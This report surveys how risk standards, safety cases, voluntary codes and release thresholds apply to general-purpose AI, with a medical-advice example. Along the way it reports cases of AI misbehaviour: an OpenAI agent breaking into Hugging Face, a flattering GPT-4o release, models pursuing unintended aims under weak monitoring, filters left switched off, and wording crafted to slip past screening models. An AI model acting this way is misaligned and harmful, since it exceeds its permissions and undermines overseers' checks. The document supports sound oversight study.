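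Probability that both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

= 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)²

= 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about once in 10,000.

The two safeguards are a hundred times more likely to fail together than they first appeared, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard exposed to the same power cut would leave the chance of total failure at about 1 in 10,000. Reducing β from a tenth to a hundredth would lower it to about 1 in 91,000, so a separate power supply would reduce the risk far more than a third safeguard.

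Developers often screen a chatbot's answers with a second model. If both models learned from the same outdated dosage table, the second will approve the first one's mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies share many wrong answers. They did not test medical filters, but their finding suggests that β for a chatbot and its screening model could be well above a tenth. An attacker can also search for wording that gets past both models, which calculations based on chance failures do not account for.

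### What counts as a disaster

UN member states adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction in Japan in March 2015, and it runs until 2030. It is voluntary and has seven global targets, including less damage to critical infrastructure and fewer interruptions to basic services such as healthcare. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) helps governments carry it out.

Disaster risk depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. For a flood, the hazard is the rising river, and exposure is the number of people and buildings on the low ground. Vulnerability is how easily the water harms them, which is greater for a care home than for an office block. Capacity is whatever helps people cope, such as pumps, warnings and neighbours with boats. Even if the hazard stays the same, a town can reduce its risk a good deal by lowering exposure or vulnerability, or by increasing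 capacity.

For AI, the most useful idea in the Sendai Framework is to focus on the people who depend on a product rather than on the product itself. The same faulty model does more harm where patients have no nurse to call. A health ministry can find out how many hospitals rely on the model, which patients have no alternative, and how long each ward can keep working with paper records.

The Sendai Framework's scope looks wide enough to cover some generative AI failures. According to PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*, it includes sudden and slow-onset disasters from natural or man-made hazards, as well as related technological ones. The UN's definition of a technological hazard, quoted in PreventionWeb's *Critical Infrastructure Failure*, includes infrastructure failures and "specific human activities". A fault that stopped thousands of clinics in a morning would surely qualify.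 Bad advice given to ten thousand people, each in a different town, is harder to classify as a disaster, because the UN defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society.

PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) has 281 entries, from rogue waves to carbon monoxide, but none for AI. Fifty of them are technological hazards. The seven cyber hazards in that group are malware, data breaches, advanced persistent threats (long, stealthy intrusions), denial of service, supply chain attacks, cyberbullying and phishing, nearly all of which people cause deliberately.

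The previous edition came closer to covering an AI fault, because it had profiles on misconfigured software and on outages. The editors reorganised five older cyber profiles, including these, into four new ones about attacks, according to *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profile* (2025), by UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC). This happened less than a year after CrowdStrike's faulty update, which was an accident. In October 2025 a system error at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted more than 1,000 companies, according to the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026).

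The closest remaining entry is critical infrastructure failure, which includes digital infrastructure. Its criteria for how serious a disruption is come from EU law and include the number of users, the supplier's market share and how much other sectors depend on the service. These criteria suit a large AI supplier well, but the entry concerns services that stop working, not a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

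The lack of an entry for AI matters because governments use the list to record disaster losses, and a loss without a category is easy to overlook. There is a reasonable case for leaving AI out when the list already covers the harm it causes. The editors merged four tsunami profiles into one because a tsunami does the same damage whatever caused it, and by that reasoning a blackout caused by an AI agent belongs under blackouts. The same reasoning doesn't apply to wrong medical advice, which has no entry of its own.

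Adding an AI hazard would be simple in principle. UNDRR and ISC introduced open numbering so that later editions can add hazards, and the next free cyber number is TL0108. They also recommended that future reviews look for emerging hazards. The last update took about two years and involved 330 authors and reviewers, according to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025). Nobody has done comparable work to standardise exposure and vulnerability, and that gap would be harder to fill. For AI, it would require knowing who depends on which model.

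UNDRR's leadership has so far focused on other AI problems. In *We can – and must – harness the power of AI* (July 2025), Kamal Kishore, who heads UNDRR, treated AI mainly as a tool for disaster work and as infrastructure that floods and storms can damage. He warned that losing it could set off cascading failures. Outside scientists may struggle to broaden that focus. Gill (2026), in *Rejuvenating and strengthening the science–policy interface*, found that the web page of UNDRR's global science advisory group still listed its members from 2017–2018.

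### Medical advice from a general-purpose model

A developer that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public may state in its terms that the chatbot is no substitute for a doctor. Under Guide 51, this disclaimer does not remove medical use from the analysis, because so many people ask chatbots about their health that requests for a diagnosis are predictable. The developer can also identify vulnerable users, such as teenagers, people in crisis and people writing in a language the model handles badly. It can take these steps even if the chatbot has no fixed purpose, provided it is honest about how people use it.

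The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to assess foreseeable misuse, as Irigoyen and colleagues explain. They put chatbots in general in a lighter category, where the supplier must tell people they are dealing with AI.

The hazards of a chatbot are hard to list completely. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), chemical engineers take each pipe in a plant and ask what would happen if there were no flow, more flow, less flow, reversed flow, or the wrong liquid. The same words can be applied to a chatbot's medical answer. "More" suggests an overdose, "reverse" suggests telling a patient to stop a medicine they need, and "late" suggests mentioning the ambulance only after a long discussion of indigestion. A team could find many hazards this way in an afternoon. But it could not work through every case, as engineers can with a plant's finite number of pipes, because nobody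 can list everything people might ask a chatbot.

Doctors can estimate how severe an overdose would be but not how likely it is, because the probability changes with every new version of the model and every new group of users. ISO and IEC still allow an assessor to compare a product with similar ones. Doctors could put the same 2,000 questions to a chatbot, a search engine and a telephone nurse, then grade the answers without knowing the source of each. This would not give a worldwide failure rate, but a health ministry could use the results.

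The comparison also shows why no single limit on risk will suit everyone. A chatbot that misses one heart attack in fifty may be intolerable in a city with many clinics, but it might save lives in a district with one doctor for 30,000 people. Guide 51 allows the limit to differ between them because it ties tolerable risk to context. However, one developer is serving both places with the same model.

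Guide 51's order of risk reduction is the hardest part to apply to generative AI. Removing the hazard would be the safest design change, but the knowledge that lets a model explain a prescription to a patient also lets it get the dose wrong. Developers therefore rely on guards, such as filters with shared faults, and on warnings, which Guide 51 ranks last.

A clinic can buy a product built on the same model as the public chatbot and restrict it to booking appointments. The system then has a fixed purpose, a short list of hazards and a known operator, so most of Guide 51 can be applied to it. The methods fit a deployer's product much better than the underlying model, and they cannot help someone who uses the public chatbot directly.

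### Functional safety standards for AI

ISO and IEC examined these gaps in technical report TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing standards. Class II technology needs extra methods to cover what those standards don't, and for Class III no known methods reduce the risk enough. The ordinary code that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A general-purpose model giving open-ended medical advice would probably fall into Class III, since nobody can specify all the right answers in advance.

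Engineers can avoid this problem by keeping the model out of the safety function. A hospital could let a model draft prescriptions and have a conventional program reject any dose above the limit for that drug and that patient's weight. Engineers know how to build and test such a program, and it does not share the model's training. It can stop a tenfold overdose but not a correctly dosed prescription for a drug the patient doesn't need.

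*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar approach for cars, in which a monitor detects when the AI has failed and moves the vehicle to a safe state. A car can usually reach a safe state by slowing down and stopping. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to refuse to answer and recommend a doctor, which is not safe for somebody with chest pains and no doctor nearby. Human supervision does not guarantee safety either. In an example from TR 5469, a car slows down for black ice and the driver takes over without knowing why it slowed.

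Most progress has been on narrow functions in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, supplements the older car safety standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied it to a component that outputs a single number, an estimate of the charge left in a battery. Even in driving, the relevant standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks, according to a review of them in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026).

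ISO and IEC are expanding TR 5469 into a specification, TS 22440, because existing general standards "do not comprehensively address" AI in safety-critical systems, according to BSI, the British standards body. The first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026. TS 22440 covers AI in or around safety functions, so a public chatbot not sold as a safety device would still fall outside it.

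### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses people want to prevent and does not need a list of component failures. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon.

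For medical advice, one loss is a patient dying of a treatable illness. The diagram includes the developer, the model, the patient, the doctor and the regulator. It shows that a doctor who treats somebody harmed by a chatbot has no routine way to tell the developer. The analysis also covers harm from a model that is working exactly as its developer trained it to, such as one that agrees with a patient who wants to stop taking insulin.

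STPA can be used on an open-ended product because there are few losses to consider, even though the possible conversations are endless. It cannot quantify risk, so a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the risk is tolerable. Two teams may also draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The method has a good record in older industries, but it has mostly been applied to general-purpose AI on paper, and those analyses do not show whether fewer people come to harm.

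### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after 167 people died in the fire on Piper Alpha in 1988. The operator has to persuade the regulator that its own platform is safe enough, instead of following a checklist written for other platforms. This approach is attractive for AI because fixed rules would quickly go out of date. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 already begin with such an argument.

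A useful safety case for medical advice would make a claim that somebody could disprove, such as "For adults writing in English or Spanish, this version misses fewer emergencies than a telephone nurse service." A claim such as "Our model is safe for health questions" is too vague. The developer would support the more specific claim with graded conversations, tests of the filters and reasons for believing that the test questions resemble real ones. It would have to renew the argument whenever it changed the model, and it would need evidence in Tigrinya before it could make a case for that language.

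The main objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe already. Assurance 2.0, a newer form of safety case, requires those writing it to look for reasons their own argument might be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on it for cars. An outside reviewer with access to the AI model and the raw test results would be a stronger check.

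Early work on general-purpose models has concentrated on showing that a model lacks a particular capability. In 2024 researchers, including staff of Britain's AI Safety Institute, published a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills to help with serious cyberattacks. That argument weakens as models improve, and it doesn't work for medicine, where people use a model because it is capable. For medicine, a developer would have to show that the model is reliable across questions nobody has listed, which is much harder to prove.

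## AI risk management standards and codes of conduct

Few developers are required to write a safety case for a chatbot. A company that wants to show it takes AI risk seriously is more likely to follow a voluntary standard or code of conduct. Governments and standards bodies have written several of these for AI since 2019, and they are broad enough to cover almost any generative system. None sets a maximum failure rate, so each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

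| Instrument | Who wrote it | What document results | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD member governments | None required of companies | The OECD reviews governments, not companies |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and generative AI profile (2024) | A US standards agency | Internal records in any form | Nobody, unless a customer or regulator asks |
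| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | Policies, risk assessments and a list of controls | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | The same committee | Records of risks and how the organisation treats them | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | The same committee | An assessment of a system's effects on people | Nobody, though an auditor may read it under 42001 |
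| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | The G7 governments | A public report, if the organisation chooses to file one | Nobody verifies the answers |

### The OECD Principles and the NIST framework

OECD ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed a set drawn from them a month later, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Five of the ten principles are for governments, and the rest are for anyone who develops or operates AI and cover benefit to society, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also calls for safeguards against misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose, much as Guide 51 does for ordinary products.

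The OECD Principles are so general that almost any company can meet them, and they have influenced legislators more than companies. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use the OECD definition of an AI system in laws or guidance. Japan based both its national guidelines and its AI law on the Principles, as Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the safety session of the Geneva Dialogue on 7 July 2026 (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*).

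The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, describes a risk management process with four functions that an organisation repeats throughout a system's life: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). For example, a firm that sells clinics a note-writing assistant would first give someone the power to stop a release (Govern). It would write down who relies on the notes and how a wrong one could hurt a patient (Map), and pay doctors to grade a sample (Measure). It would then fix the faults they found, restrict the product or accept the remaining risk (Manage), though NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

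The generative AI profile of July 2024 adds twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and more than 200 suggested actions. One risk is confabulation, NIST's term for false statements that a model presents confidently. Irigoyen and colleagues highlight three of the suggested actions: testing before release, tracing where content came from, and disclosing incidents.

NIST also mentions "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and can all fail together, like the 10,000 clinics. But the actions it suggests, like the FSB's practices for banks, are for individual organisations.

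Users of these frameworks have complained of other gaps. In *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations*, Joshi, Hassani and colleagues (2025) reviewed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and several others, and met weekly with people from industry. They concluded that most frameworks describe risks in broad categories, offer little help with models bought from another company, and leave unclear who is responsible for what. The firm selling the note-writing assistant, for example, can grade the notes but cannot examine how the developer trained the model. The study is good evidence of where practitioners get stuck, but it did not measure whether these gaps led to harm.

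### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe its product must be. It has the same structure as ISO 9001, the quality management standard. The organisation adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, applies controls, checks the results and corrects problems. Dhiman counts 38 controls in the annex, under nine objectives. An organisation may leave some out if it explains why.

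Two companion standards offer advice on parts of this work. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the ISO 31000 risk management cycle to AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so an auditor has no requirements to check, although Irigoyen and colleagues list it among the certifiable standards.

For 42001, an accredited certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. To see what the certificate proves, suppose that two firms each produce 2 million consultation notes a year. The first decides that it can accept a missing allergy in one note out of 200, and the second in one out of 20,000:

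2,000,000 × 1/200 = 10,000 notes with a missing allergy

2,000,000 × 1/20,000 = 100 notes with a missing allergy

Both firms could hold the same certificate if they measure their error rates, keep records and act whenever they exceed their own limits. An auditor might well question the first firm's limit, because the standard requires the firm to consider the effects on patients, but the standard contains no figure for deciding whether that limit is acceptable.

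The auditor also examines a sample of records and interviews staff, but has no duty to test the model. If the developer replaces the underlying model in March and the auditor returns in November, the clinics will have spent eight months using a product that no auditor has examined. The certificate covers only the part of the business that the firm put forward, not the developer. According to Dhiman, certification under 42001 also does not replace showing that a system conforms to the EU AI Act.

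ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how much flattery from a model is too much, but a good management system can still prevent accidents. OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. An auditor could have asked who had the authority to delay a release over such doubts, and whether anyone recorded the reason for going ahead.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

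The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It lists 11 actions that developers of the most advanced AI should take, including testing their systems at several stages with some outside testers, watching for misuse after release, sharing information about incidents, guarding their models against theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

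Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the G7 code of conduct lists dangers that developers should test for, including cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The last of these comes close to failure at scale. The code does not specify which tests to run or what results should lead a developer to hold a model back, and many of its actions apply only "as appropriate". The G7 governments presented it as guidance to use until they developed more lasting rules.

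They then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed it. The result was a questionnaire, which 20 organisations in 10 countries tested before its launch in February 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that an organisation answers questions based on the 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. Being listed there is not an endorsement or a certificate, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

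The number of reporting organisations grew slowly at first, from 20 by April 2025 to 25 by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from an American policy research group. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the reporting framework, with questions about AI agents and separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, although a company may report without pledging.

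The first reports were hard to compare. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that companies selling to the public tend to publish descriptions of their models, while those selling to other businesses tend to put the information in contracts. A developer of leading models and a small team adapting someone else's model answered the same broad questions differently. Participants wanted a shared glossary but strongly objected to ranking the reports because it could penalise honesty.

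They have a point, since a company that admits to ten faults looks worse than one that admits to none. But a hospital choosing between two suppliers needs to compare them, and it can't tell a candid report from a polished one because nobody verifies the answers.

### How a crosswalk is made

A company that sells AI in many countries may want to follow several of these instruments and must also obey the law. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, so the company can use the same evidence for both.

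To make a crosswalk between two texts, an analyst first breaks each one into single requirements, such as "tell users about known limitations". The analyst then looks for each requirement's counterpart in the other text and compares who must act, for whose benefit, when, and with what proof. The analyst records each match in a table as full, partial or absent, and somebody who knows both texts reviews it. NIST has published crosswalks between its own framework and international standards, as Dhiman notes.

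A match between two requirements may hold in only one direction. For example, a company that publishes its test results also informs its customers, but informing customers in confidence does not make the results public.

Errors also build up when people chain crosswalks. Suppose one table maps ISO/IEC 42001 to the NIST framework, another maps the NIST framework to the AI Act, and each is right in 90% of its rows. If the errors are independent, both steps will be right for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the controls mapped from ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI Act. About seven of the ISO standard's 38 controls would then rest on a bad match.

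Dhiman mainly objects that such tables make the instruments look interchangeable. The AI Act is a law about AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, and it assigns most systems to a risk category according to a list of uses. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard about an organisation. Under the NIST framework, each organisation measures risk in its own setting. Meeting two requirements with nearly the same wording may therefore prove different things.

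### Transparency in three texts

All of these instruments include transparency, so it is a fair basis for comparing them. The OECD Principles call for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". The other texts differ on who should receive the information.

ISO/IEC 22989, a separate vocabulary standard, defines a system as transparent if stakeholders can get appropriate information about it. The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 include documentation for users, a channel for reporting problems and a plan for telling people about incidents. The organisation determines what information each group needs.

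Under the EU AI Act, the information a company must provide depends on its product. The supplier of a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with AI. The developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to the firms that build on it. The supplier of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions clear enough for them to interpret its output and use it properly. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses.

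Under the third action in the Hiroshima code, developers should inform the public by publishing a report for every significant new release. The report should include the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must inform | The organisation seeking certification | The system's supplier | The developer of an advanced system |
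| Who receives the information | Whoever the organisation decides needs it | The deployer | The public |
| What it contains | What the organisation judges appropriate | Purpose, accuracy, known limits and human oversight | Test results, limits, risks and suitable uses |
| When | Whenever its own procedures require | When it supplies the system | At each significant new release |
| Penalty for silence | It may lose the certificate | A fine | None |

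Suppose a developer learns that its model often confuses the names of medicines in Tigrinya. Under the Hiroshima code, the developer should publish this because it seriously limits where people can safely use the model. If the law classes a clinic's AI assistant as high-risk, the assistant's supplier must warn the clinic in the instructions, but need not warn anyone else. A supplier certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must have a procedure for deciding whom to tell, and could conclude that a line in the user manual is enough.

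A careful analyst would therefore mark all three pairs as partial matches. The company could save a good deal of work by using the same test results in all three documents, but it would still have to write each one for a different reader. Only the Hiroshima report would let a patient in Eritrea learn about the results.

### Attempts to map the frameworks

Infosys, an Indian IT services company with clients around the world, tried to automate this work. Syed Ahmed of Infosys told the United Nations session in Geneva that the company had expected the task to be easy and built an AI model to match the requirements, but the attempt failed. Ahmed gave the example of transparency, which in ISO standards means that a model must be explainable, but in the AI Act means that a company must have evidence such as system logs. Ahmed proposed going two or three levels below the headings and building a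 shared map of individual controls.

Ahmed's conclusion is sounder than the example. ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability separately from transparency, as a system's ability to express the main factors behind a result in a way people can understand. The AI Act also has separate articles for logs and transparency. If a specialist speaking from memory can pair the wrong requirements, a model that works from headings probably will too. Ahmed gave no error rate, and newer models may well make better matches, but they cannot decide whether a regulator will accept a partial match.

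Japan has found it easier to compare two voluntary frameworks. Its officials are working with members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), particularly Singapore, to map the Hiroshima framework onto ASEAN's framework for advanced models. Iida reported that they had found many more similarities than gaps, and that social or cultural differences explained most of the gaps.

The agreement between the two texts is encouraging, though agreement is easier when neither text is binding. Explaining a difference between the frameworks also doesn't remove it. If one framework called for developers to test in local languages and the other did not, a report written for the second would omit the information that readers in the first framework's region most needed.

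Dhiman proposes a shared taxonomy for ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act. The taxonomy compares them on five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, which controls they contain and what evidence they need. A company then keeps one library of controls in eight subject areas and links each control to the clause or article it is based on. When the EU changes a date or a category, the company can update only the affected links.

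Dhiman usefully keeps the risk ratings separate. For example, a credit-scoring tool may be high-risk under the AI Act because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, while the bank's own measurements under the NIST framework show a modest risk. The bank records both results, since the NIST result does not exempt it from the Act.

Dhiman applies the taxonomy to the credit tool and a system that supports doctors' decisions, but only as written examples, and acknowledges that field studies have yet to validate it. The taxonomy also cannot fill gaps in the three original frameworks, which Dhiman finds are falling further behind general-purpose models and agents.

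### Whether the instruments reduce harm

The Panel found that there are more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some include no way to measure it, and others cover only inputs, such as the number of hospital staff who took a course on AI, rather than outcomes, such as the number of wrong doses that reached patients. The Panel warned that governance could become symbolic without effective measurement.

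Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a physicist on the Panel, said in Geneva that the instruments are rarely tested, and that when they are, the companies that develop the AI do the testing. Irigoyen and colleagues similarly concluded that many methods for assessing AI risk remain theoretical or have been tried in only one field.

Several participants in the Hiroshima reporting process told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. These changes may well make a company safer, but the evidence for them is self-reported. The OECD has no figures on whether companies that report have fewer incidents than those that don't.

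A fair test of these standards and codes would be hard to run, so thin evidence that they work does not prove that they fail. If 2% of uncertified firms had a serious AI incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year at the usual significance level. All of the firms would also have to report their incidents honestly. Careful firms are more likely to seek certification, so certified firms might have a lower incident rate even if the standard had no effect.

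A smaller study could still be informative. A health ministry could choose at random which of 200 clinics adopt a new set of controls first, then ask doctors to count errors in a sample of notes from every clinic. Errors in notes are far more common than serious incidents, so the study would not need thousands of firms. No one appears to have run such a study for any of the instruments described here.

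### The case for voluntary standards

The best argument for voluntary instruments is that they can be produced and updated quickly. The G7 published its Hiroshima code in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, and NIST followed with its generative AI profile nine months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but most stand-alone high-risk systems will not have to comply until December 2027. The OECD added questions about agents in 2026 without needing a parliamentary vote. Some standards take longer, as the drafting of TS 22440 shows, and governments agreed on the Hiroshima code quickly partly because it is not binding.

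Voluntary texts can also suit very different organisations. A five-person company that adapts a model for farmers and a developer with a billion users can both use NIST's four functions, but with different amounts of paperwork. Australia's delegate told the United Nations session that a one-size-fits-all approach would not work, and that ISO standards offer a common baseline that countries can build on. The risk is that the larger developer uses this flexibility to do less than it should.

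Standards give regulators a common language. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) said that international standards turn legal principles into practical tools and give governments a basis for national rules. The accounting firm EY argued that countries with different laws can still align on how companies put them into practice. Both have an interest in the matter, since the IEC publishes standards and EY audits AI systems. But the spread of the OECD's definition of AI supports their view, because regulators who share a definition of "AI system" can at least compare their rules.

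Pakistan's delegate objected that a small number of states and firms write most of this language, which leaves other countries with standards that are "exported rather than shared". Earlier in the session, the IEC had described its system as open to all, with one member per country and decisions by consensus. However, membership is of limited use to a country that can't spare engineers for years of committee meetings.

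Voluntary standards can gain legal force through legislation or contracts. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a legal defence to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, according to Dhiman. Buyers can act sooner than legislators. For example, a hospital can make ISO/IEC 42001 binding on a supplier by requiring it in a purchasing contract, and can add the limit on missing allergies that the standard leaves out.

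## Testing models before release and setting risk thresholds

A hospital can write a limit on missing allergies into a contract because its staff can count them. The model underneath the product is harder to limit, since it has thousands of other uses and the hospital cannot examine it. Governments and developers have tried to limit models with risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator must take a stated action, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release. Most thresholds so far concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon. Developers have written few, if any, for everyday harms such as wrong medical advice.

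### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework that sets thresholds for severe risks and explains how it chose them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a model's risk below the thresholds. By February 2025, the British government had added more organisations to the list, according to its own page of the same title (2024).

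At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the British announcement *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies still set their own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The frameworks typically name a few dangerous capabilities, describe the level at which each becomes serious, and list the safeguards the company will then apply.

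Crossing a threshold does not have to stop a release. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and still planned to release it widely. That is consistent with the Seoul text if OpenAI's safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. The case for release then depends on how well someone has tested those safeguards.

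A company can also change its own thresholds. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, alleged that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not show that risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

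Amodei's argument has some merit, because developers set the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the relevant capabilities, and some were probably wrong. The Seoul commitments let a company change its thresholds if it explains the changes publicly. But while a boiler manufacturer cannot raise the carbon monoxide limit after its own boiler fails, nothing in the Seoul text prevents a developer from raising a risk threshold after its own model exceeds it.

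### From capability test to release decision

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic developed in 2026, shows how the procedure works. One danger Anthropic watches for is a model that can do AI research by itself, because it could help produce stronger models faster than people can check them.

The procedure starts with a capability test. Before Mythos 5 was deployed, METR, a non-profit group in California that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, so METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models and partly because Anthropic had shared some further evidence.

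Anthropic can easily compare a model with its risk threshold if the model fails most of the test tasks. Once a model passes nearly all of them, people have to estimate how much more it could do. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), nearly all of the tasks in Anthropic's best task-based tests were being passed by August, and the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" with less conviction than before.

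Someone has to check that a model's safeguards are switched on, as well as that they work. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations between contractors and Anthropic's models from May 2025 until April 2026. A laboratory test of the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed that they were not running on these conversations.

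Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, and they sometimes hold back. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model and slowed its development work while it overhauled its research systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). It did this because its agent had broken into Hugging Face.

A check at release also misses models that are never released. Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Such a model can still write code or run experiments on the company's own systems. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues for periodically assessing a whole company rather than each model at release, at least for the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

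### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR published an outside review on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

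The review is a useful check because someone who read only Anthropic's report would have come away with the same rating but much more confidence in it. Its reassurance is short-lived, because models keep becoming more capable. The review covered models as they stood in mid-July and appeared three months later.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and could not investigate the company's systems themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

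METR had far more access for a second assessment, published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's review of the February edition, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was harsher and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

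The Seoul commitments call for thresholds that let people assess whether they have been breached. If well-informed outsiders with extensive access can say only that a breach is "plausible", the threshold is too vague to trigger action by itself.

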